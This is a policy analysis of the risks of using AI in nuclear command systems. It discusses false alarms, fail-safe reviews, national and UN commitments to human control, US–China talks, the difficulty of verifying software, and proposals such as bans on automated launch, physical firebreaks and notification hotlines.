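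People also need the authority to refuse. Petrov said he received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It had a reason to discourage such questions, because a deterrent would be less credible if every crew could reconsider the president's decision. Refusal is therefore more practical at the warning stage, where an officer can report that an alarm seems false and the country can still respond later. For the president, the equivalent is a "do not launch" option that advisers present as fully as the strike options.

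Training should include false alarms. The British investigators found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on identifying false alarms. Officers whose drills simulate only real attacks learn to believe every warning. Exercises could include sensor faults, harmless rocket launches and software that gives wrong assessments with high confidence, and trainers could record how often officers catch each one. The drills would have to run on separate equipment to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

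Time is the hardest of these to provide. Training and better displays can help people use the time they have, but they cannot add to it. When a missile is 15 minutes away, a government can give its leader more time only by accepting that some of its weapons may not survive. The United States could accept that because it also has weapons on submarines, which are hard to find. A state that keeps most of its weapons in a few known places would first have to protect or hide them. Otherwise, its leader would have little more control over the decision than the crew that shot down the Tornado.

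## Which safeguards and agreements address these risks, and can they be checked?

A country can reduce these risks most through its own safeguards, because it can inspect its own software, wiring and crews. Agreements between rivals have achieved less. By December 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form, but none had accepted a way for other countries to verify that control.

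### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a country's whole nuclear force to find ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. The United States completed one in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Such a review can trace a fault across organisations, which inspectors of a single system rarely do. The false alarm of November 1979, for example, began with test software and led to aircraft taking off, and no single office was responsible for the whole sequence.

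In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on all nuclear-armed countries to extend these reviews to AI. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the appeal, argues that earlier reviewers assumed systems behave largely as designed, human judgement stays central and engineers can test a technology adequately. AI weakens all three assumptions. Developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Williams also wants reviewers to examine areas outside NC3, such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, where AI is more likely to be used first.

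Reviewers would need a list of every place where AI affects what a nuclear commander sees. This list may be hard to compile, because in 2023 the US National Nuclear Security Administration had not even finished listing the industrial systems in its own factories.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests that testers measure how often a model confidently presents false information, try it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the model and its operators together. These tests would be more informative than an accuracy trial like Northrop's, which involved no opponent. But the memo proposes that Strategic Command, which wants to use the software, help run the assessments. An independent review of those assessments would be a useful check.

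### Keep machine learning out, or let some of it in?

Avin and Amadae recommend many measures that a state could take without anyone else's agreement. They group these measures by whether the state is preparing in peacetime, noticing someone probing its systems, or responding to an attack. The table gives a selection.

| What to defend | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures | Strict protocols, secure communication, more time to decide; no autonomy or machine learning | Routine tests and simulations | Isolate the problem, identify the attacker, counter |
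| NC3 | Spare systems, isolation, formally verified code; no autonomy or machine learning | Monitoring and testing | Isolate, switch to backups, buy time |
| Nuclear sensors and intelligence | Several sensors of different kinds; no autonomy or machine learning | Monitoring and testing | Isolate, disconnect from other systems, use backups |
| Conventional sensors and intelligence | Risk assessment; treat as nuclear if entangled | Monitoring, possibly with machine learning | As for nuclear sensors |
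| Personnel | Vetting, training, protection at work and at home | Routine checks and practice attacks | Identify and expose the attacker |
| Supply chain | Trusted sources, purpose-built systems for NC3 | Monitoring and testing | Report, recall, upgrade |

Most of these measures reduce digital and physical risk, though more time to decide mainly reduces political risk. Avin and Amadae accept machine learning for monitoring networks and suppliers, but want it kept out of nuclear command and the sensors that feed it, because researchers had found no robust defence against adversarial inputs. The hardened infrared detectors of 2026 show progress since then, although hardening made them less accurate on ordinary inputs.

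The ban would be difficult for the United States to follow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Avin and Amadae also want to rule out external contracts for NC3 and nuclear sensors, but the United States buys much of this equipment from private companies. If every satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces counted as nuclear, the ban would also cover a large part of the conventional force.

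In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin would instead judge each use separately. He offers six criteria and thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets, though they don't add up to a score. The table applies them to three possible uses, and most of its entries are inferences from what those uses involve.

| Criterion | Predicting when parts will fail | Filtering missile tracks | Proposing strikes in a crisis |
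|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Yes | No, if the software hides a real missile | No |
| Civilian industry does something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| People can check the answers against known facts | Yes | For test launches, but not for a nuclear attack | No |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes, if officers can still see every track | Yes, if prepared options remain |
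| A separate remedy exists if it fails | Yes | Partly, through other sensors | No, once missiles have left |

Lin would probably agree with Avin and Amadae about the first and last of these uses. They disagree about warning, where AI could help most and its mistakes are hardest to test for.

Lin is wary of AI that merges all the warning data. He argues that it would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 simulation for a real attack, because the simulation contained the data a real attack would produce. He is right if the AI had received its data through NORAD's computers. But the satellites and radars showed no attack, so software with direct access to them could have spotted the contradiction. A reviewer would have to check both the software's accuracy and the source of its data.

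Lin also thinks AI could help strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, and software could flag reports for closer review. It could also recognise authorised staff by their gait before letting them into a restricted area. Both uses would reduce physical risk, and a human supervisor would normally have time to correct a mistake.

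Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI should be compared with what a president has today, which is a limited menu of prepared strikes and a few minutes to choose. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, staff could hardly work out a new plan in time. AI might be able to, and might also estimate the civilian deaths.

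Extra options generated by AI could make a justified retaliation less destructive. They would not help the president find out whether the attack was real, and studying them would use up some of the few minutes available to do so. Kimball wants no AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets, before or during a war. A government could get part of the benefit with less risk by using AI in peacetime to prepare a wider range of plans, which staff could then examine for months.

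### More time to decide

A government can also reduce its dependence on fast warnings. If it doesn't plan to launch on warning, a false alarm gives it no reason to fire, whether the cause is a hacker, a broken part or a misread rocket. Lin points out that retiring silo-based missiles would remove the pressure to launch them before incoming warheads arrive, although he takes no position on whether to retire them. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation.

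Su and colleagues find that states have kept their options to launch on warning or under attack, and seem more committed to them than before.

The main objection to waiting is that the country might lose the ability to retaliate. A simple formula shows when this objection is strong. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *B* the benefit of launching before a real attack arrives instead of waiting, and *C* the cost of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm. Launching early is worth it only if *q*·*B* is greater than (1 − *q*)·*C*, which means

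*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Nobody can measure *B* or *C*, but their ratio matters more than their exact size. A country with submarines at sea gains relatively little by launching its silo-based missiles before they are hit. If *C* is 100 times *B* for such a country, it should launch only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the attack is real. In the earlier illustrative example, an alarm from two independent sensors was real about 91 per cent of the time, so it would not justify a launch. For a country with a few exposed missiles, *B* is much larger. If *C* is only five times *B*, the threshold falls to 83 per cent, and the same alarm would justify a launch.

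By this reasoning, the United States could safely wait, though it would still need a way to get an order to its submarines after an attack. Weaker countries would need better-protected forces before they could do the same, and no agreement can provide those.

Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking weapons off high alert and no longer aiming them at targets, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Changing the targets gives little protection because computers can restore the old ones in seconds. Storing warheads away from missiles gives much more protection, and rivals have some chance of seeing that it has been done. But a government that feared war would want its warheads back on the missiles, and a rival that saw the convoys might conclude that an attack was coming, which could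 start a spiral of escalation.

### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have now said something about human control, but they cover different parts of the process.

| State | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022; similar wording in its 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
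| Britain | The joint paper; a 2022 promise of "human political control" at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use | Informing and carrying out decisions; political control |
| France | The joint paper | Informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | Statements after the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role", with oversight by the highest leaders |
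| India | Statement at the United Nations, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a declaration from a 2024 summit on military AI | Same wording as the joint paper |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position as of October 2025 | – |

In the 2022 paper, the three Western powers promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise could cover the assessment of a warning as well as the launch. China and India have promised less, and both could keep their promise even if software assessed the attack and recommended the response. Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders were unlikely to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway.

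These commitments are declarations of policy, not treaties, so a new government can change them without anyone else's consent. A British commitment to political control also does not specify what officials and officers below the prime minister must do themselves.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. A later president cannot simply withdraw an act of Congress, but a statement of policy usually guides officials rather than creating a prohibition that a court would enforce. The requirement is also narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers only the steps after the president decides, and the known false alarms arose before that point.

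Wider agreement has been difficult even among allies. In February 2023 the United States drafted a political declaration on military AI that repeated the nuclear promise. It removed that passage before inviting other countries to join in November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed much more discussion, according to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The wording returned in the 2024 summit declaration, which isn't binding. More than 60 countries endorsed it, but China attended the summit without endorsing it.

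Russia's statement was a change, since Su and colleagues still listed Russia in 2025 among the states without a clear position. Russia called the decisive role of people "an immutable constant". This is compatible with a version of Perimeter that leaves the last step to duty officers, but not with a fully automatic one. The statement does not show which version Russia has.

### At the United Nations

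On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies requiring that NC3 systems that include AI stay subject to human control and oversight and not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to put these policies into practice, but most of the national statements do not explain how states would do so. The Assembly's resolutions carry political weight but do not bind its members.

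The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises could have committed to more at its 2026 review conference, but the conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. Kimball writes that the five forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue talks urgently. The United States and Russia made their promises about human control in national reports, so neither had to accept the other's wording.

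In October, a General Assembly committee adopted a Japanese resolution that noted the conference's failure and called on the nuclear powers to fulfil their disarmament obligations. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted for it. Russia, China and North Korea were among the seven that voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

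Countries without nuclear weapons have been more willing to act. At a meeting on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. The treaty does not bind the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which boycotted the meeting, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

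### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have gone furthest towards regular talks. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

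Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions nuclear weapons. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Those methods could help with military software, but only if the generals on both sides take part.

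Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, which could matter if conventional attacks are the most likely route to a nuclear crisis.

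The agreement is also less solid because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's account alongside that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither Bessent's recollection nor Xi's general appeal specifies what a commander may or may not build.

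### Why software is hard to verify

Cold War arms control depended largely on things satellites could see, such as silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. Lin argues that limits on AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers work indoors and many are civilians. An inspector standing beside a military computer could not tell what it did without seeing the code it was running, and a determined government could disguise that code. Lin concludes that no country should rely on such an agreement for its safety.

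SIPRI sees similar difficulties. Inspectors who monitor the spread of nuclear weapons look for physical activity and tangible evidence, and software leaves little of either. Nuclear-armed states also have to avoid revealing design information to states without nuclear weapons. SIPRI suggests learning from a partnership of 30 countries and the European Union that develops ways to confirm disarmament without exposing secrets. However, the partnership's methods are for warheads, which inspectors can measure from outside, and nobody can yet measure a program that way.

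Perimeter supports Lin's argument, because its 1984 test looked ordinary to American intelligence.

A limit on weapons is easier to check but less relevant to automation. Kimball proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze their long-range launchers at present numbers, which he puts at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could confirm a freeze fairly well, but it would not prevent countries from installing new launch software.

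Some promises are still worth having without inspections, because a state would gain little by breaking them or could not break them in secret. The table compares five proposals on this basis.

| Proposal | Risk it mainly reduces | What outsiders could check without seeing code |
|---|---|---|
| Slower launch posture | Political | Removed missiles and, with inspections, separately stored warheads; not a leader's intentions |
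| Ban on automated launch | Political | Public threats to launch automatically; hardly anything about a secret system |
| No interference with NC3 | Digital and physical | Visible attacks on radars and satellites; only some intrusions |
| Automatic barriers to escalation | Digital and political | A physical gap between systems, if inspectors may visit; not a barrier in software |
| Notification and hotlines | Political | Whether observed launches match the notices; whether anybody answers |

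### A ban on automated launch

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes a formal commitment to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. Few governments appear to want an automated launch system, so most could accept a ban without giving up much. A ban would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false alarm.

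The ban would be weak against a secret system like Perimeter, but it would work better against the use of automation for blackmail. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent with an automated weapon has to announce it, as Putin did in the hypothetical scenario in the British survey experiments. The announcement would break the ban even if the weapon didn't exist, so other governments could respond without examining any code.

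Ford raises a possible exception for when an all-out nuclear war has already begun and a country may try to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before the enemy can launch them. He thinks there may be some logic in letting AI run that task by itself, as a warship's guns can fire automatically at incoming missiles. He acknowledges that this would contradict the Biden–Xi statement.

An exception for all-out war would undo much of a ban on automated launch. The country would have to build and connect the system in peacetime, so the only safeguard against an automated launch would be keeping the system switched off. Somebody would also have to decide that an all-out war had begun, and a false alarm could make them believe it had.

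### No interference with nuclear command

Avin and Amadae want states to refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear systems and the people who run them. They argue that this restraint serves states' own interests. The United States could lose more than anyone if a fault or an intruder disrupted Russia's nuclear command, so it benefits when that command is secure. They even suggest that rivals share defensive methods and provably secure computer platforms.

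They prefer this to deterring hackers with nuclear threats, as the 2018 American policy did. Threats have rarely stopped spying, and a victim may misjudge who broke in or whether anyone did. Making a cyberattack a reason for nuclear retaliation would therefore create another way for a false alarm to start a war.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a partial precedent. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately if it detected signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement gave a country that detected interference a reason to ask questions before retaliating, and it required no inspections.

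A ban on interference would be harder to define. Intelligence services want to know whether a rival's weapons work, and software written for spying looks much like software written for sabotage. Satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces would also be valuable targets in a war. A state that listed the satellites it wanted to protect would tell the enemy which mattered most, but without a list, an attacker could plausibly claim not to have known which were off limits.

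A promise not to interfere with nuclear systems would be easiest to keep for equipment with only a nuclear purpose, and easiest to check when an attack left wreckage. A government that discovered a hidden program in its network would still have to identify who put it there. But if all the suspects had made the promise, whoever was responsible would have broken it and would find the intrusion harder to justify. That would give a government more reason to call off an operation that offered only a small advantage.

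### Automatic barriers to escalation

Kimball uses "tripwires" and "firebreaks" to mean automatic devices that block a step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. His clearest example is keeping AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from the system that launches weapons. An intruder who corrupted the warning software could then mislead an officer but could not send anything to a missile.

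A barrier could also prevent software from raising alert levels until an officer agreed. This would stop two automated systems from driving up each other's alert levels in minutes, though two frightened governments could still do so over several days.

Ford sees the greater danger in conventional war. Software trained to win a battle quickly might recommend striking an enemy command post because it directs tanks, even though the enemy also uses it to control nuclear missiles. One barrier could be a list of targets that no system may attack, or even recommend for rapid approval, until a senior person has considered how the other side would react. The list would need constant updating and would omit any site whose nuclear role intelligence had missed.

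A bug or an intruder could make a software barrier block a genuine order, and a country that feared this might install a way around it. Physical separation, such as leaving out a cable, avoids this problem and is simpler. Inspectors could also see it, although they could not be sure that no other connection existed. A barrier mainly protects its owner from its own machines, so a government has good reason to build one even if it distrusts other countries' barriers.

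Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Foreign readers could not confirm these reports, but they could compare them from year to year and ask why, for example, a sentence about human control had been removed.

### Notices and hotlines

Notification is the easiest of these measures to check. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. The other side detects the launch by satellite and can compare it with the notice. Neither side has to reveal any software, and a launch without a notice is immediately obvious.

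Launch notification can fail if the notice doesn't reach the right people. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but it apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. A program could help by delivering every notice directly to the warning centres and displaying it beside a matching track. It should not remove the track from the screen, because an attacker could announce a harmless launch and fire something else.

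States cannot announce accidents in advance, so they need hotlines to explain them. After an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India reportedly did not use the hotline between the two armies and took two days to explain publicly. The new US–China channel could help if an AI failure resembled a military move, but only if both governments consider a malfunctioning warning system or a runaway drone an incident worth reporting.

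States would have to report a failure within minutes, perhaps before they knew its cause and while it was still embarrassing. Regular test calls would show whether someone with enough authority answers at night. A shared code would help that person tell a real call from one made with a forged voice.
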